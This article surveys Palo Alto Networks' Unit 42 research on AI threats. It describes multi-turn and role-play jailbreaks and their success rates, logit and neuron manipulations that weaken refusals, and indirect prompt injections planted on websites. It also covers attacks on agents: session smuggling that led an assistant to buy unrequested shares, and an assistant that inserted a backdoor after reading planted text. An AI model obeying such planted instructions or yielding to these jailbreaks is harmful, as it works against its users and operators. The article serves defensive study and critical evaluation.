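# Palo Alto Networks Unit 42: research on LLM jailbreaks and AI-enabled threats

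## Unit 42, its business and the reception of its AI research

Unit 42 is a division of Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company in Santa Clara, California. It does threat intelligence (research into who attacks computer networks and how), incident response (getting an attacker out of a network and finding out what happened there) and security consulting. The parent company sells firewalls, cloud security and monitoring software to more than 70,000 customers. Palo Alto Networks (2026) reported revenue of $11.48 billion for the fiscal year that ended in July 2026. Since 2023 Unit 42 has also studied generative AI, both as a target of attacks and as a tool for attackers.

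Palo Alto Networks (2014) introduced Unit 42 in July 2014 together with its first paper, *419 Evolution*, whose title refers to the section of Nigeria's criminal code on fraud. The team's name comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which 42 is the answer to the ultimate question. Unit 42 began as a research group and had published more than 650 reports by 2021. In 2020 the company bought Crypsis, an incident response firm. According to Palo Alto Networks (2021), Crypsis had over 140 consultants, who handled more than 1,300 incidents a year. The company merged them with the researchers in April 2021 and kept the Unit 42 name. In the announcement, *Wendi Whitmore leads new Unit 42 organization* (2021), it made the commercial link explicit by promising new services that would "closely complement" its products.

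Unit 42 draws on three sources of evidence, which support different claims. Telemetry, the data that the company's products send back from customers' machines, covers many organizations, but only those that bought the products. Incident response cases provide detail about real attacks, but only those that someone noticed and hired Unit 42 to investigate. Laboratory tests can show that an attack works, but not that anyone is using it.

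### AI research since 2023

Unit 42's early work on ChatGPT, in April 2023, covered scammers who were registering lookalike web addresses and running copycat chatbots. In 2024 its analysts tested in a laboratory whether generative AI could write malware, and Palo Alto Networks published the results in *The Unit 42 Threat Frontier*. They asked a model for sample code for common entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques. Many samples did not work, and those that ran were brittle and could each do only one task. The analysts also needed jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse, because the model gave them nothing useful once it detected a malicious request.

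The model did better when the analysts gave it published articles about an existing piece of malware to imitate. It could write something that looked and behaved like the original if the original was simple and the articles explained in detail how it worked, but it failed with more complex malware. "A 15-year-old without any knowledge can't stumble on generating malware," said Rem Dudas, a senior threat intelligence analyst on the team, who added that somebody with a little more technical knowledge could get a long way. In a separate demonstration, colleagues used public recordings to clone the voice of Wendi Whitmore, then the head of Unit 42, in less than half an hour and for one dollar.

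These findings concern the models of 2024 and are now dated. They are still useful for judging the team, because the team published a result that it called "underwhelming" and that did little to help sales. The experiments also had a product use, because the analysts wanted large numbers of imitation samples to test and strengthen the company's defenses.

In late 2024 the team turned to the chatbots themselves, starting with two jailbreaks it named Deceptive Delight and Bad Likert Judge. It later studied AI agents, coding assistants and the services that host models. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it take actions such as reading mail, running code or moving files. Threat analysts and security researchers employed by the company do most of this work. Since 2026, Unit 42's consultants have also used AI models to look for weaknesses in customers' networks, with the customers'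 permission.

### How the tests keep score

Most of the research concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained to continue text, which underlie chatbots and agents. Many companies that deploy an LLM add a content filter, a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks what looks harmful. "Guardrail" is the general word for any such protection, whether developers train it into the model or add it as a filter.

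Suppose a team sends a chatbot 20 harmful requests five times each, making 100 attempts. When the team asks directly, it gets 4 harmful answers, so the baseline is 4%. It then wraps the same requests in a jailbreak and gets 60 harmful answers in another 100 attempts, an attack success rate (ASR) of 60%. With a content filter switched on, the ASR is 6%.

These invented results can be reported accurately in several ways. The jailbreak raised the success rate by 56 percentage points, or fifteenfold, and the filter cut it by 54 points, or 90%. If the team instead counts a request as broken when any of its five attempts works, the same 60 successes might cover 18 of the 20 requests, a success rate of 90%.

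With thousands of answers to check for harmful content, testers usually use an LLM judge, a second model that scores the first one's answers. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (Wu, Wang and Liao, 2025), a chatbot defense study unconnected with Unit 42, used a typical scale: 0 for general or academic discussion, 0.5 for an answer with specifics that nobody could act on, and 1 for complete or nearly complete instructions. A tester who counts scores of 0.5 and above as successes will report a higher ASR from the same transcripts than one who counts only scores of 1.

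Prompt injection is text that an AI system wrongly treats as instructions. It is indirect when the attacker hides the text in material the system reads, such as a web page. The user is normally the victim of an indirect injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. An agent makes the attack more dangerous because it can act on the planted instructions.

### What the company sells

On April 28, 2025, during the RSA security conference in San Francisco, Palo Alto Networks announced that it would buy Protect AI, a startup founded in 2022 that specialized in securing AI systems, and launched its own AI security platform, Prisma AIRS. Security Boulevard's *Palo Alto Networks to Acquire Protect AI, Launches AI Security Platform* (2025) cited reports of a price as high as $700 million, but the company did not disclose a price at the time. Palo Alto Networks (2025) later recorded in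 its annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the deal closed on July 22, 2025 for $634.5 million, of which $607.4 million was cash and the rest replacement stock awards. The company valued Protect AI's existing technology at $70 million and booked $515.8 million as goodwill, which it attributed mainly to the workforce and the expected benefits of building the technology into its own platforms.

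In its quarterly report for the period to October 2025, Palo Alto Networks lists five functions of Prisma AIRS: model security, posture management (tracking an organization's AI systems and their configuration), red teaming (attacking one's own systems to find weak points), runtime security and agent security. These functions overlap with much of Unit 42's research agenda. Jailbreak tests support the case for red teaming and runtime filters, studies of model hosting for model security, and attacks on agents for agent security. In Palo Alto Networks' *Letter from our Chair* in November 2025, chief executive Nikesh Arora told shareholders that AI "introduces a new, vast, and complex attack surface" and presented Prisma AIRS as the response.

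Palo Alto Networks (2026) told investors on its September 2026 earnings call that Prisma AIRS had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of active contracts, within four quarters of general availability. None of the company's earlier products had grown so fast. Prisma AIRS still accounts for only about 1% of the $9.10 billion in recurring revenue that the company reported for its newer security products.

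Unit 42 also sells its own services. The 2024 malware study points readers toward its consulting and security assessments, and its research articles usually end with a section on the company products and services that address the threat. In April 2026 it added a larger offer, which Palo Alto Networks described in *Introducing Unit 42 Frontier AI Defense* (2026). Consultants use the strongest available AI models to find the weaknesses an attacker would most likely exploit, then draw up a plan and help carry it out. Buyers also get six months' free use of three company products. Public sector customers don't qualify, and neither do organizations that already use any of the three, which makes the free period look very much like a way to win new customers.

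SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks to run OpenAI cyber models inside customer networks* (2026) reports that Unit 42 gets OpenAI's specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber through a restricted access program and has consultants check what the models find. Sam Rubin, who runs Unit 42's consulting and threat intelligence, said that the team had briefed more than 1,000 security teams since the launch. Unit 42 also said that 36% of the exposures it had identified matched no entry in the public catalog of known software flaws. Outsiders cannot check this figure, which may well be right, because the evidence is inside customers' networks. Nine days later, Palo Alto Networks announced in *Unit 42 Defends Organizations Against Next-Gen Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that the service would also use Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Unit 42 therefore depends on two of the AI developers whose products a research team like this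 would want to test.

AI has become central to the parent company's plans. Arora told investors in September 2026 that the latest advances would be "durable tailwinds" for the business. In November the company agreed to pay $4.5 billion in stock for Applied Compute, whose platform trains and runs open-weight models (models anyone can download), according to the filing summary in secwatch.observer's *Palo Alto Networks Q1 FY27 revenue $3.44B (+39%), raises FY27 guide* (2026).

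### Reception

Trade journalists readily covered the jailbreak research. In SecurityWeek's *‘Deceptive Delight’ Jailbreak Tricks Gen-AI by Embedding Unsafe Topics in Benign Narratives*, Eduard Kovacs reported an average success rate of 65% across eight unnamed models and repeated Unit 42's explanation that models have a "limited attention span". SC Media's *New LLM jailbreak uses models’ evaluation skills against them* covers Bad Likert Judge in more detail, including baselines, the spread between models and the effect of content filters as well as the headline rate. Neither reporter quoted a critic, an expert from outside the company or a maker of one of the models. SC Media also repeated the 65% figure for Deceptive Delight, so both articles' figures for that technique come from the same measurement.

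Researchers at Keysight, a maker of test equipment, reported in *Camouflage & Distraction* that they had replicated Deceptive Delight. In June 2025, Keysight added the attack to BreakingPoint, a product that customers use to test their own defenses. This is outside confirmation that the attack works, but it doesn't verify the 65% success rate, because Keysight gave no rate of its own and is another vendor with a product to sell.

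Unit 42 withheld the names of the models in both studies, so nobody else can check the rates by running the tests on the same systems. Academic groups often make such checks possible. Wu and colleagues, for instance, tried attacks from a published collection on GPT-4o, so other groups can repeat the tests and dispute the results.

The coverage has also confused jailbreaks with prompt injection. SecurityWeek and Keysight both describe Deceptive Delight as prompt injection, although the user is the attacker and nobody has planted anything in the material the model reads. A company that buys protection against one may wrongly assume it is protected against the other.

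### The researcher who sells the remedy

Palo Alto Networks profits when its customers worry about AI, which is an obvious reason to question Unit 42's research. Nothing in the record supports the claim that the researchers made things up, but their choices about what to test and publish could still skew the picture. Unit 42 decides which attacks to develop, which models to try them on, what counts as success and which results to publish. It could leave out failed attacks, which make dull articles, without lying. The public would then see a selection of the attacks that worked, each measured by the people who designed it, with the kind of product the company sells as the recommended solution.

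This concern applies more to the company's forecasts than to its experiments. In April 2026 the company predicted that attackers would gain access to AI as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos within about six months. In May Palo Alto Networks (2026) wrote that the timeline had "accelerated significantly" and immediately presented its Frontier AI Defense service as the answer. The new timeline is not based on an experiment that readers can examine, and customers who wait to see whether it was right will miss the period in which the service was supposed to help.

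One reply to the objection involves the Cyber Threat Alliance, a nonprofit that Palo Alto Networks helped found, through which competing security companies exchange information about attacks. Unit 42 often notes in its threat reports that it has shared its findings with the other members. These rivals can then protect their own customers without buying anything from Palo Alto Networks, and they have the expertise to notice a bogus threat. However, they are a friendly audience because they all sell security, and they mostly exchange information for blocking attacks, which would not expose an inflated success rate.

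Disclosure to vendors is a stronger check. When Unit 42 reports a flaw in a named product, the maker can try to reproduce it and has good reason to object if the account is wrong. A fix is decent evidence that the flaw was real, but it does not show how likely an attack was. Readers cannot check the jailbreak rates for unnamed models this way because they do not know which maker to ask.

Some of the work also goes through peer review, including a jailbreak paper at NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers there have no stake in sales of Prisma AIRS and can demand comparisons that a company blog would leave out, but they seldom rerun the experiments. Most of what Unit 42 publishes about AI appears on the company's website, where its own staff decide what is ready to publish.

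## Jailbreak tests on language models and their filters

Unit 42's first jailbreaks work over several turns of conversation. Safety-trained models usually refuse a plainly harmful request, but they refuse less reliably when it is split into stages or mixed with harmless material.

### Two jailbreaks from 2024

Unit 42's *Deceptive Delight*, from October 2024, describes a jailbreak that hides an unsafe topic among pleasant ones in a story. The researchers suggest that the model's "attention span" leads it to focus on the harmless parts and overlook the dangerous one. This explanation is an analogy with human readers, and their experiments did not test it.

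The researchers wrote 40 unsafe topics in six categories, such as violence and self-harm, and built five versions of the attack for each topic. They ran every version five times on each of eight models, for a total of 8,000 trials. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and from 0 to 5 for quality (how detailed and relevant it was). A trial counted as a success only if both scores were 3 or higher. Direct requests succeeded 5.8% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the jailbreak.

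The second score is sensible because it excludes vague answers that only touch on a forbidden subject. But 3 is just above the middle of the scale, so an answer could count as a success without being much use to a criminal. The researchers justify using an LLM judge by citing earlier work in which one agreed with the correct labels 90.7% of the time.

The 8,000 trials are also less informative than 8,000 independent ones would be, since they all come from the same 40 topics. Jailbreaks succeeded most often on violent topics and least often on sexual and hateful ones, so a different mix of topics would have changed the average success rate. The third turn of the conversation usually had the largest effect. Harmfulness scores rose by 21% and quality scores by 33% from the second turn to the third, while a fourth turn added little and made some models more cautious.

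Unit 42 switched off all content filters for the test. The 64.6% figure therefore measures the models' safety training, and a company that runs a chatbot behind a filter can't use it to estimate its own risk. The models are also unnamed, so buyers can't use the results to choose between them.

The second jailbreak, Unit 42's *Bad Likert Judge*, followed in December 2024. It exploits the fact that a model able to grade harmful text must have learned what such text looks like. The attacker asks the model to grade text on a Likert scale, a type of rating scale common in questionnaires, and then to write examples that fit the grades. The researchers tested this on six unnamed models with a set of 1,440 cases in eight categories.

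The article reports the average gain over direct requests inconsistently, as more than 60% in the summary and more than 75 percentage points in the body. The average success rates given for the six models are 81%, 72%, 73%, 74%, 32% and 77%, with a mean of about 68%. An average gain of 75 points is therefore impossible, because the gain cannot exceed the success rate.

Much of the confusion seems to come from one category, in which the researchers tried to make each model reveal its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions, and succeeded with only one of the six. Without that category, the mean success rate is about 75% and the baseline about 12%, a gain of roughly 63 points. This is an inference from the results by category, but it would explain both statements: the summary gives the gain, and the body probably gives the success rate, mislabeled as the gain.

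The claim about filters has a similar problem. The researchers repeated the test with every available filter at its strictest setting and reported that success rates fell by an average of 89.2 percentage points. No model started above 87.6%, so the reduction must be relative, though this is again an inference. A relative reduction of 89.2% would lower a success rate of 75% to about 8%. That is still a very large effect, and probably the most useful result in the article for anyone who operates a chatbot.

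The averages also don't show how widely the models differed. One unnamed model answered 59.4% of the harmful requests without a jailbreak. The jailbreak succeeded against another model only 32% of the time overall, but more than 75% of the time for hate and harassment.

In January 2025 the team turned to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer that had just become prominent. Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* covers both earlier jailbreaks and a third, Crescendo, which starts with an innocent question and escalates gradually. The researchers tested a distilled model, a smaller one trained on the output of a larger one, and obtained phishing emails, code for recording keystrokes and instructions for an incendiary device. They wrote of "high bypass/jailbreak rates" but gave no rate, baseline or number of attempts. The examples prove that the attacks can work on this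 model, but they are no evidence that DeepSeek was easier to jailbreak than its competitors, as many readers probably inferred from the title.

### Commercial chatbots and multi-turn attacks

Most people use a model through a product, whose maker can add filters and instructions. Unit 42 expected this to make products safer than bare models. *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* reports its tests of 17 text and chat products, with results as of November 10, 2024. At least one attack worked on each product.

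The team pursued eight goals: five kinds of harmful content, plus the system prompt, training data and personal information. It used six single-turn strategies, which need only one message, and two multi-turn strategies, Crescendo and Bad Likert Judge. Each strategy had five prompts, and the testers sent each prompt five times, which makes 2,550 single-turn and 850 multi-turn attempts per goal across the 17 products. They sent the prompts by hand through the products' web pages and judged the answers themselves instead of using an LLM judge.

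For harmful content, single-turn attacks succeeded 20.7% to 28.3% of the time, depending on the goal, and multi-turn attacks 39.5% to 54.6%. Part of this difference arises because the team compared the two multi-turn methods it had seen work best with a wide range of single-turn ones, a bias that Unit 42 acknowledges. One of the six single-turn strategies is mainly a way to extract training data and never produced harmful content. Without it, the single-turn range would be about 25–34%.

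The best single-turn strategies succeeded more often than the two multi-turn ones, Bad Likert Judge and Crescendo, which averaged 45.9% and 43.2%. Storytelling, which wraps the request in fiction, succeeded 52.1% to 73.9% of the time, and role play 48.5% to 69.9%. The success rate of an older strategy, which tells the model to adopt an unrestricted persona called DAN ("do anything now"), had fallen below 10%, probably because developers had trained their models against it.

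Confidential information was much harder to get. The testers extracted no personal data, and only one product leaked training data. The best strategy for obtaining system prompts worked 9.9% of the time.

All these products have changed since 2024, and the best recent evidence on multi-turn attacks comes from a competitor, Cisco, which sells network equipment and AI security. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for Cisco, named every model and published both rates for each. The success rate of multi-turn attacks ranged from 7.89% against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning. Turning on reasoning, which lets the model work through a problem before it answers, cut the rate for Grok to 43.47%.

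Several models that looked safe against single prompts were easier to jailbreak in conversation. The attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from 2.19% to 11.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. But it fell by 26 to 35 percentage points for all three Amazon models. Cisco had already tested eight open-weight models in *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), and later said the multi-turn success rates in that study were two to ten times the single-turn rates.

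In the Cisco study, Conley and Chang tested models without filters or system prompts, and their prompt collection deliberately included attacks with high success rates. The developers have since released newer models. Even so, the results support Unit 42's point that a low success rate for single-turn attacks is poor evidence of safety in a long conversation. The best and worst models differed by 80 percentage points, a gap that an average over unnamed models can hide.

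### How well the filters work

A filter can fail by letting an attack through or by blocking a harmless request. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* measures both kinds of failure in the filters of three unnamed cloud platforms, using tests finished before March 10, 2025. All three platforms ran the same underlying model, with every safety filter at its strictest setting. The team sent each platform 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 single-turn jailbreaks from JailbreakBench, a public collection. It chose those jailbreaks because they had already worked on a model.

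| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked at input (of 1,000) | Jailbreaks blocked at input (of 123) | Jailbreaks missed at input | Harmful answers delivered with only the output filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65 | 58 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 112 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 131 | 114 | 9 | 6 |

The article gives 51 misses for Platform 1, but 123 minus 65 is 58, and it does not explain the difference. Platform 2 performed best with either figure. Platform 3 caught two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but raised 125 more false alarms. Math questions triggered 95 of its 131 false alarms. A company that set its filters this strictly would soon get complaints from users. The large filter effect in the Bad Likert Judge test calls for the same caution, because the team also used the strictest settings and did not report false alarms.

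With the input filters off, the model itself refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks, which left 14 answers for the output filters to catch. The three platforms' filters stopped 9, 13 and 8 of these. Unit 42 concludes that output filters often fail when the model's training has failed. That fits two of the platforms, but 14 prompts are little evidence for a general rule. The comparison also includes no Palo Alto Networks product, so it doesn't show whether the company's own filter would do better.

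Unit 42's later *Open, Closed and Broken* (March 2026) raises more serious doubts about filters. Refusals depend partly on how a question is worded, so researchers automatically generated 100 variants of a forbidden question about each of four weapons. They sent these to one closed model, two open models and an open-source content filter. The closed model gave forbidden information for 5, 8 and 16 of the 100 variants on three of the weapons, and for 90 on torpedoes. One open model did so for 1 to 4 variants per weapon and the other for 20 to 75. The filter classified 97% to 99% of the variants as harmless.

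Unit 42 repeats its advice to put a filter in front of every model, although this result appears to contradict it. The result is weaker than it looks, because the article gives no figures for the original questions, so readers can't tell whether the filter would have caught them before the rewording. Some edits were also random, and a few variants may no longer have been clear requests for anything. The scoring was uneven too. A model failed only if it produced information about ingredients, whereas the filter failed as soon as it mislabeled a question. The most likely reason the result differs from that of Bad Likert Judge is that the earlier test used all the filters of commercial services on both questions and answers, while this one used a single filter on questions alone.

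An LLM judge that replaces a simple filter can still be bypassed. Unit 42 also reported in 2026 that inconspicuous changes to a text can make such a judge allow what it should block.

### Refusal inside the model

Two research papers from Palo Alto Networks ask what safety training changes inside a model. Both name the open-weight models they use.

Before a model picks each word or word piece, it gives every candidate a score, called a logit. Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, the jailbreak paper accepted at NeurIPS 2026, look at these scores at the very start of the answer to a harmful request. They take the highest logit among words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", and subtract the highest among words that open a compliant answer, such as "Certainly":

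gap = top refusal logit − top affirmative logit

A positive gap means that the model leans toward refusing. The refusal word's likelihood relative to its rival grows exponentially with the gap, so at ordinary settings a gap of 1.5 makes it about 4.5 times as likely. Li and Liu measured the gap on 520 harmful prompts before and after safety training. The median rose from −3.8 to +1.5 in a small Qwen model, from +0.8 to +12.7 in a small Llama model and from +2.4 to +14.8 in a small Gemma model. The scale depends on how each model divides up words, so the medians are a poor guide to which of the three is safest. But training raised the gap on at least 97.5% of the prompts in each model.

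Training makes a harmful answer less likely but doesn't remove the model's ability to give one, so a short piece of added text can get the model to start complying, and it often continues. Li and Liu report success rates of 38% to 96% across 13 models, counting an answer only if it both complied and stayed on the subject. They checked their LLM judge against 300 answers that they had labeled themselves without knowing which method produced them, and found good agreement.

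These rates count a prompt as broken if any one of eight added texts works. With a single try, the method and a control that used random characters both averaged about 31%. With eight tries, the method reached 76.9% and the control 54.4%, so about half of the method's gain comes from trying more often. The paper attributes the rest to variety, because the method's eight texts are less likely than random ones to fail on the same prompts. The advantage is largest on some of the best-protected models. On the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, eight tries with the method succeeded on 37.9% of prompts, against less than 5% for either of the two alternatives.

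A filter that looks for unnatural text barely affected the attack, because the added words read like ordinary language. Llama Guard 3, a filter model that checks the answer's content, cut the attack's success rate from 76.9% to 17.5%. Finding the texts also requires access to the model's full scores, which commercial services rarely provide. Li and Liu tried texts from open models on Anthropic's closed Claude Haiku 4.5, and the attack succeeded 5.4% of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 4.0% for a simple baseline.

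Unit 42's *Logit-Gap Steering*, a short blog article about an earlier version of the paper, describes a much stronger attack than the current paper does. The article claims a success rate above 75% on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, while the paper's best result on that model is 50.4%, against 41.5% for a baseline. A stricter definition of success may account for some of the drop.

The publicity for the second project differs more from the paper than it did for the first. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) looked for the individual neurons, a network's small computing units, that drive refusal. They compared each neuron's activity on a harmful prompt and on a slightly altered copy, then ranked the neurons by how much the change in activity affected the refusal gap. Switching off the top 50 of the 350,208 neurons they examined in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, shrank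 the gap by 64% on the prompts they had used to find the neurons. Switching off 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%.

On a standard set of 520 harmful prompts, switching off the 50 neurons changed the format of the response 80% of the time. Only three of the 520 answers complied with the request, and all three carried disclaimers about illegality. In 296 cases the model dropped its stock refusal and warned that the request was illegal or unethical. Another 96 answers were hedged and hard to classify. Liu and colleagues describe the result as "A Thin Template Layer Over Robust Safety" and conclude that the 50 neurons control which kind of refusal the model gives, but not whether it refuses.

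The blog article on the same research repeats only the first half of that phrase. Unit 42 writes that refusal "lives in a thin template layer" and lacks a robust, distributed defense. It gives the 80% figure but omits the three answers out of 520, so a reader would naturally assume that the model had become dangerous on 80% of the prompts. Unit 42 then recommends Prisma AIRS for the protection that the thin layer can't provide.

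A smaller test in the paper fits the blog's alarm better. With the same 50 neurons turned off, the answers to 12 of 14 prompts changed from refusal to what Liu and colleagues classify as compliance. That test used only the first 60 tokens (word pieces) of each answer, which may be too few to show a warning that comes later. The larger test is the better guide to harm, although the 96 unclear answers leave some room for dispute.

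Unit 42 also proposes a "safety fragility score", a ratio that takes seconds to compute and predicts how far the refusal gap falls when the neurons are switched off. It explained 81% of the variation in that fall between 13 models. On Qwen3-4B, however, a large fall mostly meant a differently worded refusal, and the same intervention had no effect on Gemma-2-9B. Switching off neurons requires a copy of the model, so users of a hosted chatbot can't do it.

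## Attacks on AI agents, coding assistants and model hosting

Unit 42's studies of AI agents, coding assistants and model hosting describe attacks in which a system accepts text, a tool, another agent, a name or a set of permissions without checking it properly. Most of the evidence comes from proofs of concept by researchers rather than attacks seen in real use. The main exception is the study of live websites.

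### Trust in text

An LLM receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any web page it reads as a single stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. Palo Alto Networks' *New Frontier of GenAI Threats* (2025) sorts more than 30 attack techniques by their effect:

- **Goal hijacking** gives the system a different task from the one its user or operator set.
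- **Guardrail bypass** gets around the safety rules, as a jailbreak does.
- **Information leakage** extracts private data or the system prompt.
- **Infrastructure attack** uses the model to misuse or damage the computers and services connected to it.

A web page can contain hidden text telling any AI that summarizes it to include a recipe for flan. If the AI complies, the technique is indirect prompt injection and the effect is goal hijacking. One technique can have several effects, and Palo Alto Networks argues that the effects matter more to defenders because techniques keep changing. Anvilogic's *Unit 42 Urges Understanding of Prompt Attacks Amid Rapid GenAI Expansion* lists the families of technique as prompt engineering, social engineering, obfuscation and knowledge poisoning (planting hostile material in sources the model consults). Unit 42 reports that some attacks succeeded as often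 as 88% of the time against certain models, but this maximum doesn't show how well a typical attack works.

In March 2026 Unit 42 published a study of indirect prompt injection on live websites, based on the company's telemetry. Unit 42 identified 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing the injected prompts and described 12 cases. The most common aim, in 28.6% of detections, was to make an AI produce irrelevant output. In another 14.2% the aim was to make it destroy data, and in 9.5% it was to get harmful content past an AI moderator.

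Most of the methods were crude. The largest group, 37.8%, put the instructions in plain view, for example in a page's footer, and 85.2% relied on social engineering, such as a false claim of authority. A more elaborate page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments, and contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad checker approve the advertisement. Other pages had instructions for agents to send $5,000 to the attacker's account, rate a job candidate as extremely qualified or write only good things about a spa.

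Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case where such text fooled an ad checker in real use, and it reports no confirmed success in the other cases. It also doesn't say how many pages it found or searched, so the percentages show the mix of aims but not how common the attacks are. The severity ratings depend on what the text asks for, so an order to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent with database access ever reads the page. One page rated critical also told AI systems to stop scraping, so its owner may have wanted to keep AI companies away rather than hurt anyone.

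The study claims that indirect injection is "being actively weaponized". This is fair if it means that fraudsters are planting the text, which other reports support. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers reports by Google, which searched a collection of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month, and by the security company Forcepoint. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes Forcepoint's findings, which include attempts at fraud and data destruction. A Forcepoint researcher told the magazine that the damage depends on what the AI has permission to do, so a browser AI that can only summarize is low-risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns documented by the security company Zscaler, one that posed as software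 documentation to run a payment scam and one that impersonated a cryptocurrency service.

Unit 42 opens its article with a notice telling AI agents to treat the examples as educational and not to follow them. This is a sensible precaution, but it works only if the agents obey an instruction they find on a web page.

### Trust in tools and other agents

In May 2025 Unit 42 reported tests of an investment assistant that its researchers had written. One agent talks to the customer and passes work to two others, which read financial news and manage the customer's shares. The researchers built the assistant twice, once with CrewAI and once with AutoGen, both open-source frameworks for combining several agents in one application. The two versions had the same instructions, models and tools, and the researchers ran the same nine attacks on both.

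Eight of the attacks needed only an ordinary customer's access. Three of these revealed the assistant's agents, their instructions and the descriptions of their tools. The other five misused the tools to reach a server on the internal network, collect credential files, obtain a cloud access token and read other customers' transactions in two ways. In the ninth, an attacker planted instructions on a website that the assistant read, and the assistant sent the customer's conversation to the attacker.

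One of the two attacks on transaction records required no deception. The customer asked for a transaction by its number, and the tool returned it without checking that it belonged to that customer.

Unit 42 blames design and configuration because the attacks worked with both frameworks and exploited choices a developer could have made differently. For instance, the database tools lacked basic checks and the web reader had unrestricted network access. The argument is mostly convincing, but the researchers built the weak application themselves, so the study can't show how common such weaknesses are in real products. Both versions also used CrewAI's ready-made web reader, and Unit 42 writes that the default settings of agent frameworks' sandboxes (isolated environments for running code) are often insufficient. Frameworks with loose defaults are therefore partly to blame for weaknesses in the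 applications developers build with them.

The article gives no success rates. It also reports no response from the frameworks' makers, who had no specific flaw to fix. Unit 42 published the code and data, so other researchers can repeat the attacks.

All the agents in that test belonged to one application. In October 2025 the team turned to Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that lets agents from different makers communicate and delegate tasks. The agents remember earlier messages, so an exchange can run over many turns. In an attack Unit 42 calls agent session smuggling, a malicious agent accepts a legitimate task and slips extra requests into the exchange before it delivers the answer.

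The researchers demonstrated this with a financial assistant that asks a malicious research assistant for market news. In one test, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions that got the financial assistant to reveal its instructions, its list of tools and its conversation with the user. In the other, the research assistant used hidden instructions to get the financial assistant to buy 10 shares the user had not asked for. A user in an ordinary chat window would see only the market news.

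The attacker must first get the victim's agent to connect to the malicious one. Unit 42 considers this a low barrier but has not seen the attack in real use. It found no flaw in A2A itself, so there was nothing for a vendor to patch. The share purchase also required knowledge of the assistant's tools. It worked only because the assistant could trade without asking the user, which is risky even when no malicious agent is involved.

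The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard for connecting LLM applications to outside tools and data. A program that offers tools through MCP is called a server. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) had already explained that a malicious server can steer a model before anyone uses its tools, because the application shows the model the server's descriptions of those tools. Unit 42 examined sampling, a less familiar feature that lets a server ask the user's own model to generate text.

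Its researchers wrote a server that summarized code as promised but added hidden requests, and connected it to a widely used coding assistant. In three proofs of concept, they got the model to:

- write an unrequested story, about 1,000 words long, that the user would pay for but not see;
- keep talking like a pirate when the user asked further questions;
- save a file on the user's computer, with the only notice buried in the summary.

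These attacks require the user to have connected a malicious server, or a legitimate one that an attacker has taken over. Hiding the story also depended on this assistant condensing the server's output before displaying it, and Unit 42 acknowledges that other applications may behave differently. Practical DevSecOps' *What is MCP Sampling Abuse?* adds that most MCP applications either don't support sampling or have permissive default settings, which leaves the number of exposed users unclear. Unit 42 withheld the assistant's name to be impartial and reports no response from its maker.

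In a related study from September 2025, Unit 42 examined coding assistants that work inside a programmer's editor. In a simulation, it asked an assistant for code to analyze a small set of attached social media posts, one of which contained planted instructions. The assistant wrote the code but included a backdoor disguised as a step for collecting more data. This function would fetch commands from an attacker's server and run them.

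The attacker only needs to get text into material that a programmer will attach. The planted text didn't have to specify a programming language or a place for the backdoor, because the model worked out those details. The programmer still had to run the code, although Unit 42 notes that some assistants can run commands themselves.

Unit 42 also confirmed two weaknesses that others had found in GitHub Copilot. A coding assistant refused a harmful request in chat but answered it through autocomplete after the user typed the beginning of a compliant answer. This fits Li and Liu's finding that a small push at the start of an answer can make a model comply instead of refusing. Some assistants also let users contact the underlying model directly and supply their own system prompt, so someone who stole a session token could sell access to the model. Unit 42 expects these weaknesses to affect many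 products, but it doesn't name the ones it tested or report any fixes.

### Trust in names and permissions

Hugging Face is a website where developers share models, each identified by an account name and a model name. When an owner deletes an account, anyone can register its name again. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes how an attacker can do this and upload a malicious model under the old model's name. Software that still refers to the original then fetches the attacker's version.

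A deleted model normally causes an error that a developer may notice. But if the owner moved the model to a new account before deleting the old account, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new location and the software keeps working. If a stranger then registers the old account's name, the redirect breaks, but the developer sees no interruption.

Saraf and Balassiano looked for abandoned names in the model catalogs of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services for building and running AI applications. They took over one name from each catalog and uploaded a model with code that gave them remote access to the environment running it. On Vertex AI they reached only an isolated container with limited scope, but on Azure they gained an initial foothold in the user's cloud environment. They then removed the malicious code.

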